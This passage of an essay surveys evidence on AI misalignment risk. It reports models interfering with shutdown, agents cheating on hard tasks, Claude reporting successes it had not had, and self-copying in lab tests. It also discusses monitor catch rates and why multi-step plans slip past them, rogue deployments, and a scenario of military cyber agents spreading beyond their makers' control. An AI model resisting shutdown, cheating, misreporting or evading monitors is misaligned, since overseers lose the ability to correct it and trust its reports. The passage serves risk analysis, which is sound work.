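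Other results from that year depended on the wording of the instructions. The research group Palisade gave models simple mathematics problems and warned that their computer might shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped interfering when told clearly that the shutdown took priority. This suggested that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. But Palisade found in further tests that some models, especially xAI's Grok 4, still interfered after being explicitly told not to.

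All of these models are now out of date, and contrived scenarios can't show how often such things happen in practice. Developers have also tried to estimate the danger from models they use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating to "low", although the company thought the evidence might still support "very low".

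Anthropic supports its "low" rating by arguing that its models probably aren't very good at acting covertly, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It also argues that if a model were misaligned only in certain situations, the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

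In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

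The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the company removed nothing. In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR had much more access for this second review. It again found the risk of catastrophe low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

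If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards or training improve too. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control needs no technical breakthrough. They could answer that better monitoring and tighter access controls are ordinary engineering, and the METR reviews don't rule that out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but probably not one robust enough to last. The assessment covered 44 incidents of misalignment, and 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.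 Minor misalignment of this kind is now common and well documented, but nobody has reported a model in real use that follows a lasting plan against its users.

The same summary gives a catch rate of more than 80% for monitoring in artificial scenarios. How much protection that offers depends on how many actions the harm takes. If a monitor independently catches four out of five harmful actions, and the company switches the system off after the first catch, a plan that needs five such actions gets past the monitor about once in 3,000 attempts, while a harm that takes one action gets past it once in five. Most sabotage inside a company probably takes several actions, but firing a missile at the wrong building takes one. Anthropic also considers its own use of its models a more likely source of catastrophe than use by its customers. These assessments are therefore a poor guide to a model that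 helps an army choose targets while an enemy tries to deceive it.

### Military cyber agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a specific way a state could lose control of a military AI system. They argue that people who warn about AI are too vague about how it would cause a disaster, while people who study autonomous weapons concentrate on physical machines. They compare a rogue drone to an industrial accident because it eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, which software doesn't need.

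In one scenario, a state builds an AI agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks on its own. States already threaten one another's electricity, water and fuel supplies, so the state would probably design the agent to attack these. A small country might also want such an agent as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed the country's government. The agent then spreads copies of itself across computers in many countries, and nobody can be sure of having removed them all.

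The evidence for each part of this is uneven:

- **The separate stages of an attack.** Dubber and Lazar matched existing AI tools to each of the seven stages that security experts usually distinguish. But several of their examples are hackers who asked a chatbot for help, which is a long way from an agent acting alone.
- **A whole attack by one agent.** In mid-2025 Dubber and Lazar called a reliable system of this kind a technical possibility rather than a fact. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. People still chose the targets and made the key decisions, and Claude sometimes reported successes it hadn't had.
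- **Copying itself and surviving removal.** Researchers have reported models copying themselves in laboratory tests. Nobody has shown one surviving for long on other people's networks against a serious effort to remove it, and METR's findings suggest that the agents of early 2026 couldn't have.
- **Escaping the state that built it.** No known case exists. Dubber and Lazar suggest that a deployment might go wrong, or that an agent might break out during development, but they explain this much less fully than they explain the attack.

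Some critics think such agents would be too fragile, but Dubber and Lazar reply that NotPetya and a similar program, WannaCry, did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt. The comparison also supports the critics, because those programs took up only a few hundred kilobytes and could run on ordinary office computers, while a capable AI model may be a million times larger and need expensive chips. Dubber and Lazar admit that spreading a model across distant machines would slow it down, but they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years, particularly if a rich state pays for the work.

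The scenario doesn't require an agent with goals of its own. Dubber and Lazar allow that an agent might discover that copying itself is useful, which would be misalignment if its makers hadn't wanted it to do so. But the makers might also build in that ability deliberately, to stop an enemy from destroying the agent. The agent would then be more like the drifting mines of 1905 than like Sforza, because it would still be carrying out its original order after its owners wanted to cancel the order.

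Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on cyber agents would work, since the software is cheap, easy to deny and hard for inspectors to find. They advise governments not to give cyber agents to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to contain the software. They also want water and power companies to keep manual controls and offline records. These measures would help against ordinary hackers too. Narayanan and Kapoor, who take a much calmer view of AI, also recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe.
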